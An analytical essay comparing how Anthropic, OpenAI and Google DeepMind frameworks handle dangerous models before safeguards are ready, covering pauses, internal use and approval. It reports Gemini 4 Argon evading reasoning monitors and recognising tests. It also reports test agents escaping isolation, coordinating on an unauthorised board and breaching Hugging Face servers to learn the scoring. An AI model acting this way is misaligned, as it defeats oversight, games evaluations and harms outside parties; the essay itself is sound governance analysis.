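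OpenAI also has a new system, the Control Room, that can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, which is an improvement on relying on each research team to build its own off switch. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something gives the instruction. Under the August procedure, up to an hour could pass between a warning sign and the decision to pause, and the Control Room does not shorten that delay. The automatic stop does shorten it for the one failure it covers.

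These measures could form a large part of a Critical standard, but the post describes OpenAI's practice, and the company has not presented it as a new edition of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had already rated another model Critical without waiting for a new edition. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, and planned to open it to all approved customers of the same programme within weeks. Researchers using the model had developed working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

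On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for safety standards that all developers would share. OpenAI is not known to have published a successor to version 2 of its own framework, so the framework still includes the instruction to halt and the High safeguards, and still does not specify the Critical safeguards.

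## What must Google DeepMind do when mitigations are missing?

Google promises not to release a dangerous model until it has judged the remaining risk acceptable. It makes no explicit promise to stop training the model, and it restricts only some internal uses. Its first framework, published in May 2024, mentioned putting development on hold, but the latest known edition, version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), has no such passage. Google used the terms of this edition when it assessed Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026.

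Google calls its safeguards mitigations. Security mitigations protect a model's weights against theft and tampering. Deployment mitigations, such as monitoring, account checks and training the model to refuse harmful requests, counter misuse or misaligned behaviour while the model is in use.

### Alert thresholds and response plans

A critical capability level is the smallest set of abilities with which a model could cause severe harm if nobody added mitigations. Version 3.1 has five such levels, three for misuse and two for AI research. The misuse levels cover weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation, which Google still calls exploratory. For misuse, Google measures the extra harm compared with a world without generative AI, so a model can reach a critical level even if a rival already sells an equally dangerous one.

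When a model reaches the alert threshold below a critical level, Google assesses how close the model is to that level and how much risk it poses, then draws up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of applying mitigations. If the risk is still acceptable and the critical level is distant, the plan may instead be to move the alert threshold.

Suppose the alert threshold for hacking is a score of 60 on some test and the critical level is 80. (Google's real thresholds can also draw on expert judgement.) If models gain 12 points between assessments, one that scores 62 sets off the alert, the next scores 74, and the third crosses the critical level at 86. Google has two rounds to prepare. But if a model scores 58 and its successor gains 25 points, the successor sets off the alert and crosses the critical level in the same assessment, before Google has a response plan.

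Google may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for the buffer. It can also raise a threshold that has proved too sensitive, though this leaves less time between the next alert and the critical level. The framework doesn't require Google to announce such a change.

The buffer is hardest to use for the lower of the two AI research levels. A model reaches this level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result. The acceleration must already have happened, so the interim period will begin before anyone can confirm this unless the alert comes well beforehand. Anthropic avoids this problem by counting the progress it expects. Google also gives no figure for a substantial acceleration, whereas Anthropic requires a doubling.

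### How the hold disappeared from the text

In version 1.0, Google planned to design its early tests to leave an adequate buffer before a critical level, and it promised a response plan for any model that passed them. If the mitigations weren't ready by then, it would pause further deployment or development, or add other protocols, such as more precise tests. This was meant to ensure that no model reached a critical level without suitable security, or was deployed at that level without suitable deployment mitigations.

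This promise was looser than Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, because Google could choose more testing instead of a hold. But Google's duty to act began at the warning, before the model was dangerous, and either option had to achieve the result Google had specified. If better tests showed that a model was about to cross a critical level without adequate security, only a hold would have achieved that result.

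By 2025 Google had softened the wording to say that the response plan "may" involve pausing deployment or development if the available mitigations seemed insufficient. Google could then comply without planning a pause, whatever the tests showed.

Version 3.1 still requires a response plan after an alert but no longer mentions a pause. Its list of changes includes the new tracked levels, stronger recommended security and a section on governance, but not the removal of the pause. The independent analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that version 3.1 was the only edition Google published without a press release.

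Google also became less definite about when it would have mitigations ready. Version 2.0 described preparing mitigation plans "in advance of when such capability levels are attained". In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, which announced version 3.0, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that Google applies mitigations before models reach critical levels. Under version 3.1, Google applies them that early "where appropriate", and it may choose the specific mitigations after a model has reached the level.

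### Misuse

The strictest rule in version 3.1 limits release. Once a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google develops safeguards, tests them and estimates the remaining risk. External deployments "take place only after" the responsible internal body has found that risk acceptable. In effect, this halts release until then, with no exceptions.

For a model at a critical level, the risk assessment must include a safety case, an argument that Google has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. The framework has no fixed list of safeguards, so strictly speaking none can be missing. The interim period ends when reviewers accept the safety case.

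Google can make the argument easier by limiting the release, because it considers the number and type of users in its assessment. A hacking model that is too dangerous for millions of anonymous users might be acceptable for 50 vetted security firms. This is sensible, but it means that "acceptable" has meaning only for a particular release, and Google sets no numerical limit on risk.

Google also considers the safeguards on other companies' models. If a rival has released an equally capable model with few mitigations, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Unlike OpenAI's competitor clause, this comparison requires neither a public acknowledgement nor stronger protection than the rival's. It is a routine part of the assessment, like OpenAI's "baseline risk".

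The framework doesn't require any of these misuse safeguards for internal use or further training. Google also has no clear duty to act if the safeguards fail after release. Its assessments, safety cases and mitigations "may be updated" in response to incidents, and material changes to a safety case go back for review, but the framework doesn't require Google to restrict or withdraw the model in the meantime.

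### Security of the weights

Security is the only condition that version 3.1 attaches to further training. For models that reach a critical level for misuse, Google recommends what it calls Security Level 2+. This is level 2 on RAND's scale plus extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, such as background checks, simulated attacks and a 24-hour response team. Google recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research, and level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI. The levels refer to RAND's goals, so Google need not adopt the specific measures RAND lists.

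Google considers the risk of further developing a model at a critical level acceptable if the model's weights have the recommended security, or if Google otherwise judges their security adequate. Read strictly, this rule would halt training of any model with inadequate security. But Google does not say what it will do when the risk is unacceptable, whereas OpenAI's framework uses the word "halt".

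Google can also judge its security adequate because it matches that of other models with similar abilities. Suppose Google and a rival can each automate AI research, and both protect their weights at level 3 instead of the recommended level 4. Google could cite the rival's security as evidence that its own was adequate. If the rival did the same, neither would have a reason to improve. Google may even decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, which would make protecting them from theft unnecessary.

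Google justifies these exceptions by arguing that strong security at one company does little for society if others leave equally dangerous models exposed. It writes that "the frontier AI field as a whole" must adopt level 4. This argument resembles Anthropic's case for separating its own plans from its recommendations to the industry. Google's argument is weaker for a company that is ahead of the others, because a thief who wants the most capable model can't get it anywhere else.

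### Misalignment and AI research

Version 3.1 has two tracked levels below its critical levels, for risks of significant but not severe harm. One covers weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the stealth level if it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further mitigations, Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control.

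Google promises to periodically assess the risk from misalignment in such a model, including from high-risk internal uses such as building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable without additional safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, Google will apply them. This is the closest the current text comes to an interim provision, but it sets no deadline and leaves open whether Google must stop the use until the safeguards are in place.

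Google can also accept a model at the stealth level if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the harmful tendencies that would make misalignment dangerous. That judgement relies on tests of behaviour, which are less informative if the model recognises them as tests. Google does not offer this option at the critical levels for AI research, where high-risk internal use and external deployment need approval and a safety case, but further training needs only adequate security.

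| Situation | Google's wording | Binding? | Does it depend on other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reaches an alert threshold | Google "will assess" its closeness to the critical level | Yes, but the contents of the response plan are open | No |
| Google wants to release a model at a misuse level | "only after" internal approval | Yes | Partly, because their models count in the assessment |
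| A model reaches a critical level | A safety case "will" supplement the risk assessment | Yes | Partly, for misuse |
| Google protects the weights of a model at a critical level | "recommend" | No, Google may judge other security adequate | Yes |
| Google wants high-risk internal use of a model at the stealth level or an AI research level | "only after" internal approval | Yes | No |
| Internal use at the stealth level proves too risky | Additional safeguards "will be applied" | Yes, without a deadline | No |
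| Safeguards fail after release | Mitigations "may be updated" | No | No |
| A critical level poses an unmitigated public danger | Google will "aim to share" information with governments | No | No |

In the earlier example, the developer discovers on 1 May that its model has crossed the threshold, and its safeguards start working on 1 September. If the capability level concerns cyber attacks and the model is unreleased, Google could not release it to the public until it judged the risk acceptable. Meanwhile, it could let a few trusted organisations use the model if it considered that risk acceptable. It could use the model internally throughout, and could also train it further if it judged the security adequate. If the model were already on sale in May, the framework would not clearly require Google to withdraw it.

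### Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not published a model card, its summary of a model's abilities and safety tests. Critics thought Google had broken promises to the US government and at an international summit. The updated edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 9 May, about six weeks after the launch. The model had reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks but not the critical level.

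Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, the day Google released Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. The model reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An alert only calls for preparation, so Google did not have to delay the release. But outsiders can't press a company to prepare if they learn of the alert on launch day or later.

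Reporting improved in November 2025, when Google launched Gemini 3 Pro and published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) the same month. Gemini 3 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. According to an excerpt in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google made the same finding for Gemini 3.1 Pro and said it continued "to deploy mitigations in this domain". That statement doesn't specify which mitigations would have to be ready if the next model crossed the critical level.

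Google had about 17 months' notice on cyber attacks, from the May 2025 card to its report on Argon. That is a long time for a threshold that Google describes as only marginally below the critical level. Abilities may have risen slowly, or the early tests may have been too easy. Either way, the buffer worked as Google designed it to, because several models set off the alert before one came close enough to the critical level to need a restricted release.

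### Gemini 4 Argon

Google first gave outsiders access to Argon on 30 September 2026, starting with cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, which gives selected organisations early access. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), these defenders and Google's internal teams would get a version without cyber guardrails. Other customers had to wait while Google strengthened safeguards against cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. In a launch post quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google said it would "iterate on guardrails" with early testers before a wider release "as soon as possible".

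For the defenders, vetting replaced the missing guardrails. This is reasonable, because a model that refuses to discuss attacks is of little use to people who look for flaws. But protection then depends on how well the defenders are chosen and how secure their accounts are. Anyone who broke into one of those accounts might be able to use Argon without the guardrails until Google noticed.

Google published its findings on Gemini 4 Argon after outside access to the model had begun. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's approach to the model's safety on 13 October, 13 days after the first outside access. Google's framework allows a small, low-risk external deployment without a full capability assessment if an internal body accepts the risk.

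In the summary that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google wrote that it could not rule out that the model, without mitigations, was "approaching" three levels: the critical levels for cyber attacks and biological information, and the tracked level for stealth. It said it had added mitigations in response.

"Approaching" is weaker than the language OpenAI used for Astra in August, when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. The difference matters because Google's framework requires a safety case only once a model reaches a critical level. Google was doubly cautious about stealth. It could not rule out that Argon was approaching the critical level, which itself describes a model that Google "cannot rule out" would undermine human control.

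The mitigations included classifiers, account enforcement, and monitors that watch Argon's reasoning and actions and can stop its work. Google considered monitoring the reasoning one of its most effective techniques, and it avoided training the model directly against the monitors because that might teach the model to hide its reasoning. But thezvi reports that Argon could often defeat this monitoring when it had a reason to, though it then did worse on hard tasks. This seriously limits the only safeguard the framework gives as an example for internal use. Argon was also much better than earlier models at recognising tests, and the evidence was mixed on whether this distorted the results.

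Google found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole. Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. This puts Argon below the acceleration level, but Google gives no number for "substantially", so an outsider can't tell how far below.

Google devoted 217 pages to Argon's safety, far more than the 14-page model card, but readers still can't use them to check every decision. thezvi complains that Google kept its description of the mitigations vague to protect trade secrets, and that he often couldn't tell what a score meant. For example, Google's model card reports that the results of attacks by its testers "satisfied required launch thresholds", but readers can't learn much from this without knowing the thresholds.

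Argon is also the clearest example of the release rule affecting a launch. Google had finished the model and wanted to sell it, but held back general access while it worked on safeguards. It was still adjusting them after more than a year of alerts on cyber attacks, so the early warning did not ensure that they were ready on time.

### The case for and against a commitment to stop

METR (2025) lists commitments to stop deploying models if dangerous abilities emerge before suitable mitigations as a common element of safety policies. Google's release rule makes this commitment for models it has not yet released, so thezvi's criticism that no company is "willing to commit to anything" is too broad. The criticism is fair for training, which Google no longer commits to hold, and for models already on the market. The Argon review acknowledges that all three companies' practical decisions have seemed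 reasonable so far, but warns that overall judgements of this kind fail if a company lacks a strong safety culture.

The independent analysis of version 3.1 considers it an improvement, mainly because of the tracked levels and Security Level 2+, but finds the governance section thin and the framework too dependent on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. The release rule is binding, but Google decides when a model has satisfied it. A company under pressure to launch could follow the rule exactly and still accept too much risk.

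Google argues that the measurements are too uncertain for automatic rules. It concedes that its assessments often involve subjective analysis, and it wants mitigations to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". The Gemini cases partly support this position. If every alert had required a halt, Google would have had to stop in the spring of 2025, even though two later models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still fell short of the critical level for cyber attacks. Such a rule would have been very disruptive and given Google a strong reason to set its alert thresholds too high.

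But the defence is a reason for Google not to stop at every alert, and version 1.0 never required that. It let Google respond with better tests if the danger was unclear, and reserved the hold for cases in which a model would otherwise cross a critical level without protections in place. Google could restore that sentence and keep its early alerts and flexible response plans. It would only have to accept that training stops if the buffer fails and the security isn't ready.

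## May training and internal use go on while release is held back?

OpenAI and Google hold back the general release of a model with dangerous cyber abilities until they consider its safeguards good enough. They are more permissive about training and internal use. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber attacks.

### One model under four policies

Suppose that on day 0, halfway through training, Model X becomes able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and its developer discovers this the same day. This ability meets OpenAI's Critical level, and we assume it also meets Google's critical level for cyber attacks. The developer's safeguards against misuse and misaligned behaviour, and the stronger security for the weights, will be ready on day 90. No rival has a comparable model, so the competitor clauses don't apply.

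The table shows what the developer may do before day 90. An asterisk marks an answer that is open to dispute.

| Activity | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 (Critical) | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the training run | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Forbidden until OpenAI specifies the safeguards, then permitted on conditions* | Permitted if security is adequate* |
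| Training a stronger successor | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Permitted on conditions, or forbidden like the run itself* | Permitted if security is adequate* |
| Internal deployment | Not mentioned | Not forbidden, but Anthropic may have to report on it | Permitted on conditions* | Permitted if security is adequate* |
| Access for a few customers | Not forbidden, but Anthropic would consider tiered access | Not mentioned | Permitted if the safeguards are sufficient for those customers* | Permitted if an internal body accepts the risk |
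| General release | Not forbidden, but Anthropic would consider a phased release | Not forbidden, but Anthropic may have to report on other risks | Forbidden until the safeguards are sufficient | Forbidden until an internal body accepts the risk |

The example makes the frameworks look better than they are, because it assumes the developer notices the crossing at once. Google requires a full assessment only before a model's first external deployment, and checks earlier versions "as appropriate". If it first tested Model X on day 60, it could finish the run and use the model internally for two months without knowing that any conditions applied. OpenAI also tests significant agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that it deploys only internally, and it tests unfinished models if it forecasts a severe risk during development.

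### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

In version 2.2, Anthropic listed cyber operations as an ability that needed investigation. It planned to consult experts, test its models before or after deployment, and consider limiting access to the most capable ones. It set no threshold because it thought stronger safeguards might be unnecessary, for example if the same abilities helped defenders. The table of thresholds in version 3.4 has no entry for cyber attacks.

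Other parts of the two policies might still apply to Model X. A model that can attack well-defended systems by itself can probably also complete software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Version 2.2 treated that ability as a checkpoint by which Anthropic aimed to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard or come close, but missing this aim would not have stopped the training run. Under version 3.4, Anthropic might have to publish an analysis within 30 days if Model X also made sabotage inside the company much more likely.

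Even with a gap in its policy, Anthropic might not release such a model to everyone. *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*, a Slovenian report on Google's restricted launch of Gemini 4 Argon, notes that Anthropic similarly limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted organisations.

Version 2.2 would have been much stricter if Model X had crossed the lower threshold for biological weapons instead:

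- **Finishing the run:** Anthropic would probably have had to stop until it met the ASL-3 Security Standard. The rule on pausing compares a new model with an existing one, so it does not clearly cover an unfinished Model X, but another passage restricts "further scaling" until the safeguards are ready.
- **Training a successor:** Anthropic could have started, but would have had to pause once the successor had used as much effective compute as Model X.
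- **Internal use and a few trusted customers:** Anthropic could have allowed both under controls that gave equivalent assurance, such as vetting and monitoring.
- **General release:** Anthropic would have had to wait for the full safeguards, unless interim measures could justify a launch.

If the security had been ready on day 30 and the classifiers on day 90, training could have resumed on day 30. Version 2.2 was therefore also more lenient about training than about release, but it did not allow training to resume until the security was ready. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to maintain ASL-3 protections for such a model, but does not promise to delay anything if those protections fall short.

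### The disputed answers

OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards. If it specifies them on day 14, the halt clearly covers the first two weeks. Training Model X during the other 76 days is allowed only if partial safeguards can be sufficient for training. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it paused the work that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest. This shows how the company interprets its rule, but a stricter reader could object that the safeguards had to come first.

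The halt may cover only Model X, not its successor. Even if it does, OpenAI requires additional safeguards while developing any model it forecasts will reach Critical, and it could hardly forecast otherwise for a stronger version of Model X. In August, OpenAI held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra, which suggests it accepts that the danger extends to successors.

OpenAI's instruction for Critical models mentions development but not internal deployment, although the section's heading refers to safeguards "before internal use and further development". But OpenAI does require safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. It would be strange to require less for a more dangerous model, so the most reasonable reading is that Model X needs at least these safeguards.

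OpenAI could give a few customers access before day 90 if it could show that they were trustworthy. It accepts identity checks, usage limits and gradual expansion to more users as evidence. A vetted security firm might therefore get Model X on day 20, before the classifiers for the public were ready. But this evidence only addresses the risk that customers misuse the model. If Model X might attack something on its own initiative, OpenAI would need separate evidence that it could prevent such an attack.

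Google's shortcut for small, low-risk releases wouldn't help much with Model X. It lets Google skip a full capability assessment when an internal body would accept the risk even if the model had reached a critical capability level. But Google would already know that Model X had reached that level, and would need a safety case anyway.

The disputed answers for Google depend on whether it judges its security adequate. If it does, training and internal use can continue from day 0. If it doesn't, its framework does not say they would stop.

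If OpenAI finishes its specification on day 14 and Google considers its existing security adequate, OpenAI would stop training for at least two weeks and Google would continue. Both companies would hold back general release until about day 90. Anthropic's current policy doesn't require a delay to training or release.

### The same model at High

If Model X could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets but fell short of the Critical threshold, OpenAI would rate it High and the halt would no longer apply.

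| Activity | OpenAI, version 2 (High) |
|---|---|
| Finishing the training run | Permitted with High security controls |
| Training a stronger successor | Permitted with High security controls, plus additional safeguards if OpenAI forecasts that it will reach Critical |
| Internal deployment | Permitted with High security controls, but large-scale use also needs safeguards against misalignment* |
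| Access for a few customers | Permitted if the misuse safeguards are sufficient for those customers |
| General release | Forbidden until the misuse safeguards are sufficient |

OpenAI has treated models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, so it should already have the security controls for this level. If it does, it can finish the run and start on a successor without waiting for day 90. The choice between High and Critical can therefore determine whether training continues during those 90 days, although it makes little difference to when the public gets the model. A company that wants to keep training has a strong reason to rate a borderline model High.

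Whether internal deployment may continue is open to dispute because OpenAI does not define "large-scale". A trial by 50 engineers is probably small, and giving the model to the whole company is probably large, but it is unclear how to classify a few engineers running thousands of copies at once. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also argued that this requirement applies only to models that can operate independently for long periods.

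### Why release gets the stricter rule

Keeping a model internal lowers the risk of misuse because far fewer people have access to it. As an invented example, suppose one person in a million would use a model for a serious attack. Fifty million customers would include about 50 such people, while 5,000 employees would include 0.005 on average. The company also knows who its employees are and can monitor what they do. Google relies on this difference when it requires misuse safeguards only for external deployment. It treats AI research capabilities differently because a model that automates research can also be dangerous inside the company.

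But the comparison understates the danger from employees. Anthropic points out in its recommendations to the industry that internal tools can have fewer restrictions than public products. One dishonest employee with such a tool might do more damage than many customers who have to get past classifiers.

Building and testing the safeguards also requires some training and internal use. OpenAI used smaller-scale training and evaluations to validate its safeguards while its largest training run was on hold. A ban on all training and internal use could prolong the interim period.

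But this argument only justifies the work that the safeguards need. It doesn't explain why a developer should finish the run at full speed, let alone train a stronger successor. A developer could fairly reply that it has to finish training Model X to test the safeguards properly, because safeguards that work on a half-trained model may fail on the finished one. But that reply doesn't justify training the successor.

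The third argument is about competition. If a developer delays only the release of Model X by 90 days, it loses three months of sales but keeps improving its models. If it also stops training, its later models will probably be late too, and a rival may overtake it. Anthropic uses a similar argument against pausing unilaterally.

There is little evidence on how much such a pause would cost. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI's slowdown in August may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI did not say how much the slowdown cost. It began releasing Astra 27 days after it announced that the model might be Critical, so at least a partial pause of a few weeks seems bearable. A full stop of 90 days could cost much more.

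The argument also assumes that the leading developer is more careful than the one that would overtake it. Every developer can believe this about itself, so the belief is a weak reason to continue.

### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 is the clearest evidence against treating training and internal use so leniently. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit software flaws. Axios reports that the safeguards OpenAI uses on its public products were turned off for the test. Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on these models escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

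Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI says it found only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model.

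No malicious customer took part in the breach, and withholding the unreleased model from the public did not prevent it. The breach harmed an outside company, which disclosed it before OpenAI learned, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were involved. This matters for the conditions in the tables, because a developer that permits internal use under monitoring has to notice when something goes wrong.

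The breach also showed that the tests themselves can be dangerous. To measure the most that an attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy similarly required tests without safety mechanisms. Such tests make sense because thieves and jailbreakers can get around refusals, but they mean that a developer may discover a dangerous ability by giving the model hacking tasks when it is least restrained. OpenAI's rule for large-scale internal deployment does not clearly cover such a test, even one with 1,200 agents.

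If the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have prevented the breach, as the company says, GPT-5.6 Sol was safer with customers than in OpenAI's own test environment. But OpenAI bases that claim on tests it ran itself after the breach, and it had an interest in reassuring customers.

The breach does not show that all training is dangerous. The damage fell far short of what OpenAI calls severe harm, and the agents involved could run code and use tools, whereas a model in pretraining usually cannot attack anything. Right after the breach, OpenAI paused runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. Drawing the line at access to code execution and tools is better than drawing it between training and release. Under such a rule, Model X's developer could keep training it on text in a secure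 environment but would have to wait before letting it practise hacking with real tools.

OpenAI now accepts that a model could take unauthorised actions during internal development as well as in external deployment. When it released Astra, its *Safety overview* described stricter isolation for internal work on the model. But its framework still has no equivalent rule for models rated High, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, unless OpenAI deploys them internally on a large scale.

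### Theft and faster successors

A developer saves copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. From day 0, each new checkpoint of Model X is worth stealing, even if the developer never releases the model, and later checkpoints are likely to be more dangerous.

A model that is good at hacking is harder to secure. OpenAI's framework includes OpenAI's own infrastructure among the systems a Critical model might attack. The developer of Model X therefore has to keep thieves from stealing the model and keep the model from breaking out, possibly through the same flaws.

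The developer can also use Model X to build its successor. If the model made research 50% faster, 90 days of internal use would produce as much progress as 135 days at the old rate. The safeguards ready on day 90 would suit Model X, but by then the developer might be training a model that those safeguards could not contain. This problem will probably arise sooner at Anthropic, where progress has already sped up considerably, than at Google, which found no significant acceleration.

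A misaligned model could also sabotage the training of its successors, a danger Anthropic warns about. The damage might appear only in a later model, after the developer had lifted every restriction on Model X.

Reaching the cyber threshold alone would not trigger Google's rule that such internal use needs approval. Anthropic's 14-day wait would apply, because it covers every new frontier model. If Anthropic finished training Model X on day 30, it could start using the model to improve later ones on day 44, which is 46 days before the safeguards were ready.

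## Who has to approve going ahead?

Anthropic and OpenAI leave the decision to go ahead with a dangerous model to their executives, and Google leaves it to an internal body that its framework does not name. But Anthropic needs the agreement of both its directors and outside trustees in one situation, when it justifies its decision largely by pointing to the risks its rivals already create.

Suppose a chief executive wants staff to start using a model on 1 June, before its safeguards are finished. If the board must approve, the model stays off until the directors say yes, so they can block it by doing nothing. If the executive only has to consult the board, the directors can object, but staff can start using the model anyway. If the executive only has to tell the board afterwards, the directors may first hear about the model on 3 June, when staff already depend on it. A board that can reverse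 the decision could still stop the model then, but it would have to overrule its own chief executive.

### Anthropic's two executives

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff wrote a Capability Report on how close a model was to the thresholds. If the model needed stronger protection, they also wrote a Safeguards Report arguing that the protections were good enough. Both reports went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision and could approve interim measures. Anthropic promised to seek feedback from internal and external experts, but generally only to improve later assessments. On high-stakes issues, the two executives would "likely" ask for feedback before deciding.

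The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had no vote on individual models, but if the executives decided to proceed, they had to share their decision and the evidence with both bodies "before moving forward", which gave the directors and trustees a chance to object. The executives also had to share any plan for interim measures, though the policy didn't specify whether they had to do so before the measures took effect.

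Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision. Internal experts draft the Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues, and usually from trusted outsiders. The two executives then approve the report and decide whether the company's plans for development and deployment are adequate. Anthropic promises to share their decision with the board and the trustees "promptly" after approval, but no longer promises to do so before acting on it. The trustees also receive regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards, so they may know about a plan before the executives approve it.

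Risk Reports appear only every three to six months, so Anthropic will make many decisions between them. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving the relevant ones. If Anthropic starts using a risky model internally between reports, it must explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. But the same two executives approve that report, so they may be reviewing their own decision.

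The Responsible Scaling Officer is the person inside Anthropic best placed to refuse approval. Both editions of the policy seem to require the officer and the chief executive to agree, so either could block a plan. But neither edition specifies what happens if they disagree, or who can remove the officer. The officer will find it harder to refuse if the chief executive can dismiss them.

### When the board and the trustees must agree

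Anthropic's exception covers what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models are less worrying given the risks other companies' models already pose. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trustees must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, so either can block it. The exception is well chosen because every company can use this argument.

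However, whether the trustees get a vote depends on how the executives make their case. Suppose Anthropic's security is too weak for a new model. If the Risk Report argues mainly that a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, the trustees get a vote. If it argues mainly that the model's benefits to medicine outweigh the risk, the two executives can approve the model alone, even though the danger is the same. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the comparison with rivals plays a major role, but it generally leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Executives who expect difficult questions from the trustees have a reason to play down the comparison.

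The trustees gained other powers in April 2026, when Anthropic published version 3.2. They can now request an external review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. They can also help trigger the compulsory review of models that have crossed the AI research threshold, because they can classify a public report as heavily redacted on their judgement alone.

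The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone there. They assess the company's reasoning, explain where they disagree and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but they can't block a decision. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trustees, and asks for public comments within 30 days, so the comments might be published more than five weeks after the executives approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing external review before the board and trustees review the report. This would help most when the trustees have a vote, because they could read the criticism first.

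The trustees also elect part of Anthropic's board, so over time they could replace directors who accept too much risk, but this is too slow to stop an imminent launch.

### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group receives a Capabilities Report on what a model can do, along with the Safeguards Report. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper testing. If it considers the safeguards sufficient, it recommends deployment. Otherwise it can ask for more evidence or propose different conditions, such as a smaller release. OpenAI asks the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while dealing with severe risks.

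The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. This person can reject the group's recommendation or act without the group, since the framework specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". This prevents a few advisers from delaying a launch by never finishing their review, but it also lets a chief executive in a hurry decide without their opinion. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. OpenAI limits the terms to bring in fresh perspectives, but a member who objects often may worry about not being reappointed.

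The group has authority to approve OpenAI's descriptions of how each kind of severe harm could happen and to decide, in unclear cases, whether the framework covers a model. Version 2 also requires the group to review every deployment the framework covers. OpenAI may since have loosened that requirement. The November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* appears to say only that determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

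OpenAI also has a fast track for cases in which a risk of severe harm develops quickly. The group handles the report urgently, and its chair works with the leadership on an immediate response. The fast track is not meant to speed up launches, where OpenAI has little need for it because its leadership can already act without the group.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board "may reverse a decision" or order a different course. This power is broader than the veto of Anthropic's board and trustees, because it doesn't depend on how the executives justified the decision. But the framework doesn't require OpenAI to wait for the committee or tell it about each decision in advance. If the board reverses a release, withdrawing the model won't undo any harm users have already done with it.

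OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its separate document on legal compliance, requires OpenAI to justify in writing why it accepts the remaining risk and to include the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, if a justification assumed that only vetted customers would have access, the directors would know to review the decision before a public launch. The document also gives the board of OpenAI Ireland oversight of risk for EU purposes, but doesn't explicitly let those directors block a model.

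The companies also differ in who can change the rules. Anthropic needs its board's approval. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and the leadership decides, as it does for deployments. The chief executive could therefore approve an amendment removing the instruction to halt development of a Critical model, unless the board reversed it. This matters now because OpenAI is rewriting the framework.

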